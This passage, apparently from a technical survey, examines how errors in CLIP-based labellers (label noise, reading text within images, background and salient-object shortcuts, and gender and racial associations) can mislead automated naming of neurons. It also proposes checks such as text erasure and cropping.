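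The first part is zero because training has finished, which leaves the average product of labeller error and backbone activation. If this average is zero for every pair, the layer is as good as one trained on the true labels. Otherwise, different weights would fit the true labels better. Schmalwasser and colleagues also use water and boats to illustrate this, with a labeller that predicts "boat" whenever it detects a water texture.

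For concept $t$ and backbone neuron $j$, the average product equals

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f_j,e_t)+\mathbb E[e_t]\,\mathbb E[f_j]$$

The covariance is the error term from the water example. The other part depends on the average error, so it also includes the error from a labeller that overrates "boat" by the same amount in every image.

The proof assumes that the new layer is linear apart from a standard output function, that the loss is a common one, such as squared error or cross-entropy, and that training reaches the minimum. The method of Oikarinen and colleagues doesn't strictly meet these conditions, because it maximises a similarity between cubed scores and stops training early, when the match on held-out images starts to worsen.

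### Training on wrong labels

Measuring labeller error requires knowing the correct answers, so Schmalwasser and colleagues ran their main tests on *Elements*, a set of images drawn by a program, which means every object's properties are known exactly. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues created the set for *Explaining Explainability* (2024), a study of how networks represent concepts. Its simple version combines three colours, four shapes and three textures into 36 kinds of object, such as a red striped square.

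Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a small backbone on pictures with several objects, then used single-object pictures for the concept layer and the final task. They compared four sources of concept labels: the true labels with 25% random noise, CLIP, DINOv3 (another image encoder that can score text against images), and Grounding DINO (a detector that finds objects matching a text description).

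They also used two final classifiers. The ordinary one learned to name the object from whatever the concept layer produced. The *oracle* classifier used the ideal rule for turning true concepts into classes, so it could only succeed if the concept layer's outputs matched the concepts they were named after.

| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Oracle classifier's accuracy | Ordinary classifier's accuracy |
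|---|---|---|---|
| Truth with 25% random noise | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| DINOv3 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

The layer trained on noisy labels agreed with those labels 75% of the time and with the true labels 98% of the time, so it had learned the concept without learning the noise. The layer trained on CLIP's labels agreed with those labels 79% of the time and with the true labels 56% of the time, so it had learned CLIP's errors too.

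The ordinary classifier hid these errors because it could learn to use wrongly named outputs. Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the concepts with random weighted sums of activations. On a standard set of photographs, bottlenecks with real concepts did only slightly better than bottlenecks with the same number of random sums. With enough sums, a classifier can recover the original activations and ignore the concepts. High task accuracy is therefore very weak evidence that the parts of a network are named correctly.

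Each object has three of the ten properties, so a layer that marked every property absent would have a concept accuracy of 70%. The layers trained on CLIP and DINOv3 were less accurate than that, possibly because their scores were too high overall. Too many concepts would then count as present, even where the right one scored highest. That would also explain how the DINOv3 layer could reach 0.78 with the oracle.

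#### A harder test of random noise

The result for random noise may be unusually good because Elements is easy and only a small layer had to learn from the labels. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) trained the whole concept predictor on photographs of 200 bird species with noisy labels. When they flipped 40% of the yes-or-no concept labels at random, concept accuracy fell from 96.5% to 85.4% and task accuracy fell from 74.3% to 4.0%.

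Accuracy fell to 39.6% for about 23% of the concepts and stayed at 98.6% for the rest. Park and colleagues suggest that noise makes rare concepts hard to learn. Arithmetic supports this. If a concept is present in 5% of images, flipping 40% of its labels leaves nearly 13 false positives for every true positive. In neuron labelling, too, random errors should affect specific words such as "lighthouse" more than words such as "sky", because specific words apply to fewer images.

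### Results that the theory does not explain

Schmalwasser and colleagues also used cosine similarity to compare each concept layer's weights with weights learned from correct labels. A layer trained on true labels from the same kind of images scored 0.96. The layers trained on CLIP and DINOv3 labels scored 0.05, but the layer trained on randomly noisy labels succeeded with a score of only 0.02, so the low scores aren't further evidence against the CLIP and DINOv3 layers.

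The paper's appendix describes how the measure is calculated but doesn't explain this result. The method's random starting weights may be responsible. If the backbone's activations vary in only a few directions, training changes the weights mostly in those directions and leaves their components in other directions near the random starting values. Those components would hardly affect the outputs but could dominate the cosine. Whatever the cause, the measure doesn't distinguish the layer that learned the concepts from the layers that didn't, so it can't support the claim about patterned errors.

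The noise experiment also doesn't fit the proof neatly. As in the water example, random flips of yes-or-no labels have a negative covariance with any neuron that tracks the concept, so the average product generally isn't zero. The layer can still succeed because the average label remains higher where the concept is present than where it is absent (0.75 versus 0.25 when 25% of labels are flipped). Yet Schmalwasser and colleagues report no significant correlations beyond the expected false alarms when they flip 40% of the labels. They don't discuss this result, which is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic.

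#### Error correlation and the worst labeller

To measure how closely labeller errors follow activations, Schmalwasser and colleagues correlate each concept's labeller error with each backbone neuron's activation and average the absolute correlations. Grounding DINO has the lowest average (0.142), followed by CLIP (0.152) and DINOv3 (0.155). They conclude that Grounding DINO is preferable by this criterion, but its oracle accuracy is 0.04, barely above the 0.028 expected from guessing. Across the three labellers, oracle accuracy rises with error correlation, and DINOv3 has the highest of both.

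Three labellers with such similar averages are too few to establish a real reversal, but they are enough to show that the average can't be relied on to rank labellers. Schmalwasser and colleagues observe that Grounding DINO often fails to detect the concepts. They attribute this to the difference between the natural photographs it was trained on and coloured shapes on a white background. The appendix adds correlation maps but no explanation of the ranking.

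The way the measure works suggests some reasons. If a detector always answers "no", its error is −1 wherever the concept is present and 0 elsewhere, so the error correlates with the activation exactly as strongly as the true concept does. If single backbone neurons track the concepts only loosely, this correlation will be small even though the detector misses every instance of the concept. Correlation also ignores the size of the errors and the average error, though the proof includes the average. The paper says to consider the size of the errors along with their correlation, but the ranking uses correlation alone.

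Dropping the signs also hides which words gain from the error and which lose. In the water example with patterned errors, the error for "water" correlates with the neuron at −0.29 and the error for "boat" at +0.67, so "water" loses, "boat" gains, and the name comes out wrong. With random errors, the correlations are −0.26 and −0.13, and the name stays right. A correlation of about 0.3 in size can occur with either outcome, so one has to compare the signed values for the competing words.

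### From trained layers to existing neurons

Schmalwasser and colleagues train new neurons to represent chosen concepts rather than naming neurons that a network already has, so a concept accuracy of 0.56 doesn't mean that CLIP would misname 44% of existing neurons. Elements is also an unfair test of CLIP, since it consists of simple shapes and CLIP learned from images on the internet.

Schmalwasser and colleagues found the same pattern on the bird photographs as on the drawn shapes. They compared the labellers with human annotations for 50 concepts, and the errors of all three correlated with backbone activations. Some of these apparent errors may be the annotators' mistakes. Koh and colleagues thought the bird annotations were so noisy that they replaced each bird's labels with the majority answer for its species.

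The error term plays the same role in neuron labelling, where the covariance part of the proof's average product changes the match between a given neuron and word. A concept layer matches one trained on the truth only if the average product is zero for every pair, but a neuron keeps its right name as long as no other word gains enough from the errors to overtake it. On the other hand, a concept layer can combine many backbone neurons to compensate for noise in one of them, which isn't possible when a name is based on a single neuron.

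The proof applies most directly to Moayeri and colleagues' affine map, because ordinary linear regression meets the proof's conditions. The fitted map reproduces whatever part of CLIP's error can be predicted linearly from the target's activations.

In SemanticLens, CLIP's errors affect a neuron's label through their average over the top images. If CLIP overrates "boat" by the same amount on every image, the average for "boat" rises by that amount, which can change the label. The same error doesn't affect methods that choose labels by correlation. In CLIP-Dissect's WPMI and SoftWPMI, the correction for common words can remove part of the error.

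## Checking whether the labeller has read words in the images

CLIP learned from captions that often repeat words visible in the picture. For example, the word "bakery" may appear both in a photograph's caption and on the sign over the door, so reading the sign helps match the photograph to its caption. Training therefore encouraged the image encoder to place a picture near the meaning of the words written in it. Because of this *typographic sensitivity*, a labeller that uses CLIP can name a neuron after the text on a sign, package or watermark in the neuron's top images.

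### How the effect came to light

Goh (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found neurons inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Goh also showed that a handwritten note attached to an object can make CLIP classify the object as what the note says. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that CLIP classified an apple with a note saying "iPod" as an iPod, and a dog as a pizza when the word "pizza" was in the picture.

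Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, made the first attempt to separate CLIP's ability to read words from its ability to recognise what a photograph shows. They used only the image encoder to match photographs with pictures of printed words. It matched 15.6% of the photographs to the right word out of 365 scene names, compared with 0.3% for guessing. The encoder therefore tends to represent a picture of the word "playground" similarly to photographs of playgrounds, although they look nothing alike. CLIP also represents spelling without meaning, since it picked the right string from 20,000 options for 62% of the pictures of meaningless letter strings it was given.

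Materzyńska and colleagues trained a matrix that reduces CLIP's embedding from 512 numbers to 256 and discards much of the information about written words. Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 77.2% on 180 photographs of objects with a wrong word attached, but fell from 56.7% to 50.4% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the matrix also removed some visual information.

### How strongly written words affect the scores

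*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of real photographs for measuring how written words mislead contrastive encoders. Its 1,162 pictures each show an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock with the word "taxi". Each picture also has a copy with the writing covered in the note's colour. For every picture, 99 encoders had to choose between the object's name and the written word. Their accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower when the writing was visible. Digitally added words lowered it by 36 points.

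The average drop of 26 points includes 13 weak models that made many mistakes even with blank notes and did almost no worse when the notes had writing on them. Without these models, the average drop is about 30 points. The accuracy of ViT-B/16, one of OpenAI's original models, fell from 97.6% to 39.7%. Chance is 50%, so this model scored the written word above the object more often than not. A SigLIP model of the same type fell only from 99.2% to 81.4%.

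Accuracy on the pictures with writing also depends on the training data. With one fixed architecture, it ranged from 68% to 92% across training sets. A set filtered with an OpenAI CLIP model gave 71% accuracy, compared with 89% for the unfiltered version. An encoder from another organisation can therefore inherit the weakness if its makers used CLIP to help select the training data.

SCAM always offers the written word as one of two answers. In neuron labelling, the labeller chooses from the whole concept list, which may not include the written word. A list of 20,000 common English words includes most words on signs but few brand names. A written word that is missing from the list can still affect the label through a related word that is on it. In *Reading Isn't Believing*, Noever and Noever (2021) wrote "beetle" on a picture of an apple, and CLIP chose "bee", the nearest word on its list.

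Wording the candidate labels with a prompt template, such as the one in SemanticLens, is unlikely to keep written words out of the scores. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell, 2025) applied the Stroop test to CLIP. In this psychology task, people name the ink colour of a word that spells another colour. The candidate labels were phrases of the form "The word is written in red font". On white backgrounds, CLIP chose the spelled colour in 81.1% of images and the font colour in 16.7%. On coloured backgrounds, it chose the spelled colour in 59.5%, the background colour in 38.0% and the font colour in 2.4%. None of the four other phrasings tried on coloured backgrounds made it choose the font colour more often. The size of the effect may differ in photographs, because these test images contain almost nothing except the word.

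### Finding and suppressing the parts of CLIP that read

In many versions of CLIP, the image encoder is a *vision transformer*. It cuts the image into square patches and adds one extra vector, the *class token*. Layer by layer, *attention heads* gather information from the patches into the class token, which finally becomes the image's embedding. Each head gives every patch a weight and passes on a weighted sum of what the patches contain.

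Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, pasted wrong category names onto ImageNet photographs and trained a linear classifier at each layer to predict the pasted word from the class token. At the last layer, the classifier was right over 99% of the time for every model they tested from OpenCLIP, an open-source collection of CLIP models. Accuracy was low in the early layers and rose abruptly in the second half of the network, whereas information about the object built up gradually. These results show that the word is present in the representation, but not how much it changes a score, which SCAM measures.

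To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention fell on it. If $A_{h,t}(x)$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to patch $t$ of image $x$, the head's score is

$$T_h=\sum_x\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{text}}A_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_t A_{h,t}(x)}$$

The procedure goes through the heads from the highest score down. It switches a head off if this improves accuracy on pictures with misleading text, and it stops when accuracy on clean pictures would fall by one percentage point or when ten heads in a row bring no improvement. In the smallest model, this removed 8 of 144 heads. Across five models and three sets of real photographs with misleading notes, accuracy rose by 9 to 31 points. Hufe and colleagues also raised and lowered the selected heads' attention to the patches. Raising it made the written word a more likely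 answer, so the text does influence the answer through these heads.

Two papers from 2026 look for the same heads without using category labels. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, draw random directions in the space of a head's outputs. For each direction, let $V_j$ be how far the content of patch $j$ points along it, $A_j$ the attention on that patch, and $F=\sum_j A_jV_j$ the head's total output along it. Raising the head's raw attention score for patch $j$ slightly changes $F$ at the rate

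$$A_j\,(V_j-F)$$

A head counts as a text head if the positive values of this quantity fall on patches with text unusually often for its layer. The search takes under a minute.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, instead train a network that splits each head's output into sparse features. One version applies the same attribution to these features. Another selects heads whose features respond to images that CLIP places far apart, because images that share some lettering usually have little else in common. The method can also limit suppression to cases where a selected head's output is unusually large, to protect clean pictures.

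The table gives average accuracy over five CLIP models. RTA-100 contains about 1,000 photographs of objects with a wrong word attached, and ImageNet-100 contains ordinary photographs from 100 categories.

| Method | RTA-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged CLIP | 55.1% | 81.5% |
| Dyslexify | 66.1% | 81.3% |
| Random directions | 71.7% | 81.0% |
| Sparse features, heads chosen by attribution | 70.8% | 81.1% |
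| Sparse features, heads chosen by dissimilar images | 69.9% | 80.5% |
| The same, suppressed only when output is unusually large | 67.7% | 81.4% |

The Dyslexify figures come from a rerun for the comparison. Hufe and colleagues' own results, which used more data, average 68.5% on RTA-100.

Some losses are larger than the averages. Choosing heads by dissimilar images lowered the largest model's accuracy on clean pictures by 2.9 points, or by 0.4 when suppression depended on the head's output. Dyslexify also lowered accuracy at recognising printed words by 8 to 30 points, which is bad for a labeller that has to name neurons that do respond to text. None of the methods removes the errors completely. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, describe that as an open problem for both CLIP and SigLIP.

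### How a written word becomes a neuron's name

Suppose a neuron responds to wooden crates, and some of its 30 top images show empty crates stamped with the word "apple". CLIP gives the stamped crates 0.30 for "apple" and 0.25 for "crate", and the plain ones 0.18 and 0.28. If a fraction $p$ of the top images has the stamp, the average scores are

$$\text{apple}=0.18+0.12p,\qquad \text{crate}=0.28-0.03p$$

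The label "apple" scores highest when $p$ is above two thirds. With 21 stamped crates, $p$ is above that threshold, so the labeller names the neuron after a fruit that appears in none of its images.

This is a systematic error, because the stamps appear where the neuron's activation is high. Packaging, shop signs and book covers are risky because their writing comes with a particular kind of object. Cropping removes a watermark in the corner but makes the print on a package fill more of the picture, and Westerhoff and colleagues found that larger notes cause more errors.

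Standard probe sets contain writing. Hufe and colleagues examined the head with the highest text score in one CLIP model on unaltered ImageNet photographs. The photographs fell into two groups, and the group that drew more of the head's attention contained incidental text such as watermarks and copyright tags. Text can mislead specialised encoders too. Adding misleading text to skin images lowered WhyLesionCLIP's accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%.

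A target network trained only on image categories hasn't learned from captions what words mean, so it may respond to the object, the layout of a package, or edges that letters share with other things, rather than to the writing. Noever and Noever tested CLIP and ResNeXt, an image classifier that can't read, on the same pictures. For a picture of a decorated word, ResNeXt suggested "sunglass" and "loupe" with low confidence, apparently because of the letters' shapes. This single example concerns the network's final output rather than its neurons, but it shows how differently two networks can treat the same letters.

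Written words measurably shift CLIP's scores and appear in common probe sets, so we can infer that they also change neuron labels. This inference is probably right for neurons whose top images repeat the same word, but no published study seems to have counted how many labels change when the text is removed from the images.

### Text neurons with object names

The labeller can also make the opposite mistake and name an object when the neuron responds to writing, as the neurons that Hernandez and colleagues deleted do. If such a neuron's 30 top images contain 30 different words, each word's average rises by only 0.12/30 = 0.004 at the scores used above. An object that appears in most of the images, such as a bottle or a shop front, can then easily score higher than any of the words, and the labeller names the neuron after the object.

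Adding "text" and "lettering" to the concept list may not stop the labeller from naming a neuron after the words in its images. Captions tend to repeat the words on a sign without mentioning that there is writing on it, so CLIP may score "text" low even for a page of print. The neuron may also get no name, as happened to the one Dreyer and colleagues linked to watermarks in their ox classifier.

Liu and colleagues found features in CLIP's text heads whose top images have little in common except writing. An auditor who sees top images like these should suspect a text neuron, whatever its label is. The neuron may respond to writing in general or to one particular word. Arias and colleagues found both kinds among CLIP's own neurons, along with some that respond both to a colour and to the word for it.

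### The text-erasure check

The check removes the writing and looks at what happens to the label and to the neuron separately.

1. Run a text detector on the images that determined the name, and look through them by eye for writing that it missed.
2. Make one copy of each image with all writing blurred or painted over, and another with unrelated words of similar size and colour in its place. Use a different word in each image, because a single repeated word could become the new name.
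3. Make a control copy with a blurred area of the same size where there is no writing.
4. Relabel the neuron using the edited images.
5. Run the same edited images through the target network and compare the neuron's activations with the original ones.

During relabelling, only CLIP's input should change. With SemanticLens, this means keeping the same top images and crop boundaries. With CLIP-Dissect, it means recalculating the scores but keeping the original activations, since otherwise a change in the neuron could look like a change in the labeller. With a fitted map, the text may have affected the map itself, so one has to erase the text from the training images that CLIP sees and then fit the map again.

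Erasing written words reduces their effect on CLIP. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, located the largest piece of writing in each RTA-100 photograph and filled it with the area's average colour. The share of photographs for which CLIP chose the written word fell from 50.5% to 7.6%. Hufe and colleagues blurred all detected text in ordinary ImageNet-100 photographs, and accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points. However, many of those photographs had no text to blur, so the result is weak evidence about how much blurring damages photographs that do, which is why the control copy is needed.

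Comparing scores is better than comparing names alone, because a name can switch between near-synonyms for trivial reasons. With 25 stamped crates, "apple" leads "crate" by 0.025. If erasing the stamps restores the scores of plain crates, "crate" leads by 0.10. A shift of 0.125, with almost no shift in the control, suggests that the labeller read the writing.

| Label after erasing | Activation after erasing | Interpretation |
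|---|---|---|
| Changes | Stays high | The old name came from the writing, which the neuron doesn't need. The new name is a candidate that still needs testing. |
| Stays the same | Stays high | The writing matters to neither network. The name may still be wrong for another reason. |
| Stays the same | Falls | The neuron responds to writing or to letter-like shapes, and the name probably describes an object that comes with them. |
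| Changes | Falls | Both networks use the writing, but possibly in different ways. |

When the activation falls, the copies with unrelated words help show what the neuron responds to. If any word restores the activation, the neuron responds to writing in general or to shapes that resemble it, so a name taken from the meaning of the original word is wrong. Rows of meaningless strokes can then show whether real letters are necessary. If only the original word restores the activation, in several fonts and on different objects, the neuron responds to that word. For example, "the written word apple" would be an accurate name, but "apple" would be misleading unless pictures of apples also activate the neuron.

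Some writing is part of the object, so erasing it may change both the label and the activation simply because the object is incomplete. Erasing "STOP" from a stop sign, for example, leaves a red octagon. To test whether the neuron's activation depends on the writing, one can put "STOP" on a plain white board and a different four-letter word on the sign, and see which image activates the neuron.

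## Checking for shortcuts and training-data bias in the labeller

Covering the writing in an image doesn't remove the other things that CLIP associates with a word. People usually caption a picture with its main subject, so a photograph of a polar bear on snow gets a caption about the bear. But pictures with captions about polar bears tend to be snowy, so the snow helps CLIP match them with their captions and becomes a shortcut for "polar bear".

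The training loss shows why such a word can beat the right one. If each caption consists of a single word $t$, the loss is smallest when CLIP's score for image $x$, divided by $\tau$, equals

$$\log\frac{p(t\mid x)}{p(t)}$$

plus a constant. Here $p(t\mid x)$ is the probability that someone would caption the image with that word, and $p(t)$ is the word's share of all captions. Suppose "polar bear" makes up 1 in 10,000 captions overall and 1 in 100 captions of snowy pictures, while "snow" makes up 1 in 50 overall and 1 in 5 for snowy pictures. For an encoder that represented nothing but the snow, the best scores for every snowy picture would be log 100 ≈ 4.6 for "polar bear" and log 10 ≈ 2.3 for "snow". A real encoder also represents the animal, so the snow should matter most when the animal is small, blurred or partly hidden.

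A target neuron that responds to snow can therefore get the name "polar bear", just as "dog" replaced "grass" in the four-image example. Neurons that respond to textures or parts can be misnamed in the same way, because people seldom mention the wheels when they caption a photograph of a car. The published measurements concern CLIP's answers about photographs, so the effect of this bias on neuron names is an inference.

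### Salient objects and their companions

*CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) reports that CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2 were trained mostly on single-sentence captions. A single sentence rarely mentions more than one or two things. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* measures the effect on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Each photograph contains 2.9 labelled kinds of object on average, and CLIP detected about one.

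The paper also reports CLIP's mean average precision, which measures how well the scores rank images that contain an object above images that don't. It was 36.9%, below the 65.8% expected from CLIP's accuracy on its top answer. In a later experiment with a different setup, CLIP's unmodified scores reached 64.9%, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain.

The hardest objects for CLIP included toothbrushes, handbags, spoons and potted plants, which usually appear with something else. Aeroplanes, buses, giraffes and boats were among the easiest. Heat maps of the image regions behind each score suggest that CLIP hardly separates an object from the things around it. The rider counted towards the score for "motorcycle", a dog towards "cat", and the whole picture towards "boat". CLIP is therefore more likely to misname a neuron that responds to handbags than one that responds to giraffes.

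An object's position in the image matters too. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 CLIP-family models on photographs of an object on, under or beside a piece of furniture. Each model had to choose, from four answers, the one that correctly named both the object and the furniture. All 17 did worse when the object was under or beside the furniture, where it was usually away from the centre of the image. Accuracy fell from 97.1% to 69.6% for SigLIP and from 62.9% to 31.9% for OpenAI's ViT-B/32. The furniture may explain some of this drop by partly hiding the object, but two OpenCLIP models showed a similar gap between central and off-centre objects of fixed size on textured backgrounds.

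In one example, Chew and colleagues broke CLIP's image embedding down into a weighted sum of words. "Dog" was among the three highest-weighted words when a dog was in the middle of the picture, but it dropped out of the top words when the dog was at the edge. The top words then included "woodworking", "dining" and "table". If the dogs in a dog neuron's top images are mostly near the edge, the labeller could therefore name the neuron "table".

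Cropping reduces the problem. In the COCO experiment, combining CLIP's scores from 20 random crops of each photograph raised mean average precision from 64.9% to 70.6%. In neuron labelling, one can run random crops of the top images through the target network, keep those that still activate the neuron strongly, and give only those to CLIP. If the name changes, the old one may have described a dominant object that isn't needed to activate the neuron.

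### Backgrounds

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a set of about 13,000 photographs of 45 kinds of animal. Each kind appears against one background where CLIP does well and another where it does badly. One CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky but 41.8% in trees.

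Wang and colleagues used that same model to select the photographs, keeping only animals for which its accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. The results therefore overstate how much CLIP depends on backgrounds in general, and make the comparison with ordinary ImageNet classifiers, whose accuracy fell less, somewhat unfair to CLIP. But the 20 other CLIP models the team tested also lost between 9 and 24 points, so the selection can't fully explain the drop.

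Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) later disputed that the backgrounds cause most of this drop. In *Concept Regions Matter*, they grouped similar patches of each image, blocked one group at a time from CLIP's attention and recorded how far the score fell. They counted a wrong answer as background-driven if the patches that mattered most lay mainly in the background. Only 6.7% of the errors on CounterAnimal met this test, while 60.4% were confusions between similar things, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

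CLIP got 32.1% of the easy photographs wrong and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.2% of the errors on the easy photographs and 7.3% of those on the hard ones. They therefore rose from 2.0% of the easy photographs to 3.4% of the hard ones, which accounts for about a tenth of the total increase in errors.

This count probably misses part of the background's effect. CLIP may label a polar bear on grass "brown bear" because there is no snow to support "polar bear", but this counts as a foreground error because the wrong answer is still based on the animal. The count also leaves out right answers that depend on the background. Agarwal and colleagues give an example in which CLIP recognised a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, from the water around it. This is a risk in neuron labelling because water can raise the score for "water ouzel" when the neuron responds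 only to water.

Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes against 20 kinds of background. Across 18 encoders, the background accounted for 14% to 36% of errors. The share was 16.5% for a SigLIP model and 20% to 36% for four SigLIP2 models, so switching to a newer encoder doesn't solve the problem. With smaller objects, the range across encoders rose to 28% to 51%, as one would expect if the background matters most when the object is hard to see.

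A user who doubts a neuron's name, "polar bear," can collect photographs of empty snow and of polar bears in enclosures without snow. If the neuron responds to the empty snow and not to the bears, the name is wrong. CLIP's scores for "polar bear" on the empty snow then help to find the cause. If they are high, the error comes from CLIP. If they are low, the probe set may have had too few images of snow without bears.

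### Searching CLIP for unexpected associations

Testing backgrounds one by one only finds shortcuts that someone has thought of. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, searched for unexpected ones by examining CLIP's own features. They trained sparse autoencoders with 30,000 features on the class token after the last layer. For each feature $j$, they estimated how far the score $y$ between an image and a class name would fall if the feature's activation $a_j$ became zero:

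$$R_j\approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

The derivative measures how fast the score changes with the activation. Multiplying it by the activation estimates how much the score would change if the activation fell to zero, assuming that rate stays constant. This takes one calculation for all features, whereas switching them off individually would take one run of the model for each.

They first recorded the average and spread of each feature's contribution over about 200 photographs of a class. They then measured the contributions on photographs of other things that CLIP scored highly for that class name. They treated a feature as suspicious if its contribution on these photographs was more than three standard deviations above its average for the class. People inspected the suspicious features and sorted the failures into four kinds.

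Dreyer and colleagues tested remedies by measuring how well CLIP's scores separated real members of the class from the misleading images. They used the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen real member scores higher than a randomly chosen misleading image. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Kind of failure | Cases found | Change in AUC with prompt templates and longer descriptions |
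|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine | 76 | +0.151 |
| Compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 | +0.055 |
| Written text in the image | 21 | +0.117 |
| Spurious visual correlations | 57 | −0.005 |

A better concept list can reduce the problems caused by ambiguous words and compound nouns. For example, the label "crane" is correct for a neuron that detects building machinery, but a reader may misunderstand it, so the list should contain "construction crane" and "crane (bird)" instead. Better wording did not reduce the spurious correlations, which suggests that they come from the image embeddings. Rewriting the concept list is therefore unlikely to remove a visual shortcut.

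Dreyer and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on CLIP's image embeddings, using ImageNet's class labels instead of text. These classifiers did better than text prompts on ambiguous words and written text but worse on spurious correlations. This makes sense because a classifier trained without class names can't confuse their meanings, but it can learn whatever happens to accompany a class in ImageNet. Wang and colleagues, however, found that correlations typical of web data affected CLIP more than ImageNet classifiers. CLIP and a target network trained on ImageNet may therefore rely on different cues for the same class.

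Larger CLIP models separated the images better in every category and lost less accuracy on CounterAnimal. But the largest model that Agarwal and colleagues tested had a background-driven share of 17.8%, compared with 14.0% for one of the smallest. A larger labeller should make fewer mistakes overall, but the background won't necessarily cause a smaller proportion of them.

Dreyer and colleagues used SemanticLens to name CLIP's features, with another CLIP-like model, MobileCLIP, as the labeller. They acknowledge that this labeller "may itself be affected by spurious correlations or ambiguous language". The counts in the table depend less on MobileCLIP, because people checked the flagged features by looking at the images.

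### Social stereotypes

Captions also link occupations and other social roles to the people who appear in the pictures. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) measured how much CLIP reflects these links. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images used to train several open CLIP models. For each of 2,261 words for people, such as "sailor", they took the captions that contained the word and whose pictures showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. They then measured whether CLIP placed the word closer to pictures of women or of men.

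CLIP's gender associations are largely predictable from simple counts in its training data. A straight line predicting the associations from those counts explained 57% to 71% of the variation between words, depending on the set of pictures of people.

Girrbach and colleagues also found that people their classifier labelled as Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related words about three times as often as their share of the data would predict, and people it labelled as Black about one and a half times as often. They could not tell whether CLIP learns such racial associations in the same way, because too few of the words appeared often enough with pictures of people who weren't white.

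*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) shows that this bias can change the word CLIP chooses. The researchers gave a CLIP model 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations and found significant differences between men and women in 19 of them. The model labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors. It labelled 20.1% of male nurses as doctors, compared with 3.1% of female nurses.

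CLIP may name a target neuron that responds to stethoscopes "nurse" if most of its top images show women, and "doctor" if most show men. An auditor could then conclude that the target network separates the two jobs, or even that it has learned a gender stereotype, when the difference comes from CLIP.

To check whether the labeller's gender associations affect a neuron's name, one can label the top images of women and of men separately. If the name changes while the neuron's activation is similar in both groups, the labeller's associations are the likely cause. With 15 images in each group, a name can also change by chance. *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (2025) measures gender associations in encoders, then swaps the gender labels to see how large a difference would appear without any real pattern. For a neuron, one can similarly split the same images at random many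 times and count how often the name changes.

### The ox and the steel drum

The SemanticLens audit by Dreyer and colleagues involves several of these problems. It used MobileCLIP to label neurons in ResNet50v2, an ImageNet classifier. MobileCLIP left three "ox" neurons unnamed, and people described them as "Indian person", "palm tree" and "watermark".

The labeller didn't select these three names, so they can't reflect its associations in the ordinary sense. But a person looking at top images can also mistake something that appears alongside the feature for the feature itself. The other classes for which each neuron matters can provide further evidence.

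The watermark neuron also contributes to "Lakeland terrier", "bulletproof vest" and "safe". A terrier and a safe have little in common, so the neuron is unlikely to respond to some object that appears with oxen. The best explanation is that the target has a feature that detects watermarks, or at least overlaid lettering. The text-erasure check could confirm this.

For the palm tree neuron, the other classes are "thatch", "bell cote" (a small shelter for church bells) and "swim trunks". These are compatible with palm trees, but also with tropical scenery in general or, for thatch, with the texture of long dry leaves. "Palm tree" is a reasonable guess at what the target neuron detects, and photographs of indoor palms or of beaches without palms would help test it.

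The label "Indian person" has the weakest support. Nationality isn't visible in a photograph, so the neuron must respond to something else, such as clothing, skin tone or a type of street scene. Its other classes, "butcher shop", "scale" and "rickshaw", would fit pictures of markets and streets. The paper also lists this neuron, number 179, among those that matched no word, but elsewhere labels it "long fur" and concludes that it represents long-furred animals on green grass. Unless the numbering is wrong, the neuron may respond to several things, or both names may describe what tends to surround oxen in the training photographs.

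Dreyer and colleagues then wrote text prompts for the concepts they had found and repeated the comparison. MobileCLIP now matched neurons to "Indian person", "palm tree" and "cart". Such neurons had therefore gone unnamed at least partly because the original list lacked these concepts. But the "Indian person" label could also reflect MobileCLIP's own associations. If its training data often pairs that phrase with dusty roads or carts, MobileCLIP can match the phrase to a neuron because of either one.

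The steel drum case shows the difference between a visible property and a social category more clearly. Searching for neurons related to people, Dreyer and colleagues found one they describe as "dark skin", and they report that the network uses it to recognise steel drums. In the audit of the steel drum class, the related concept appears as "Afro-American person". The steel drum comes from Trinidad and Tobago, and many of the players in the training photographs may well be Caribbean rather than African American.

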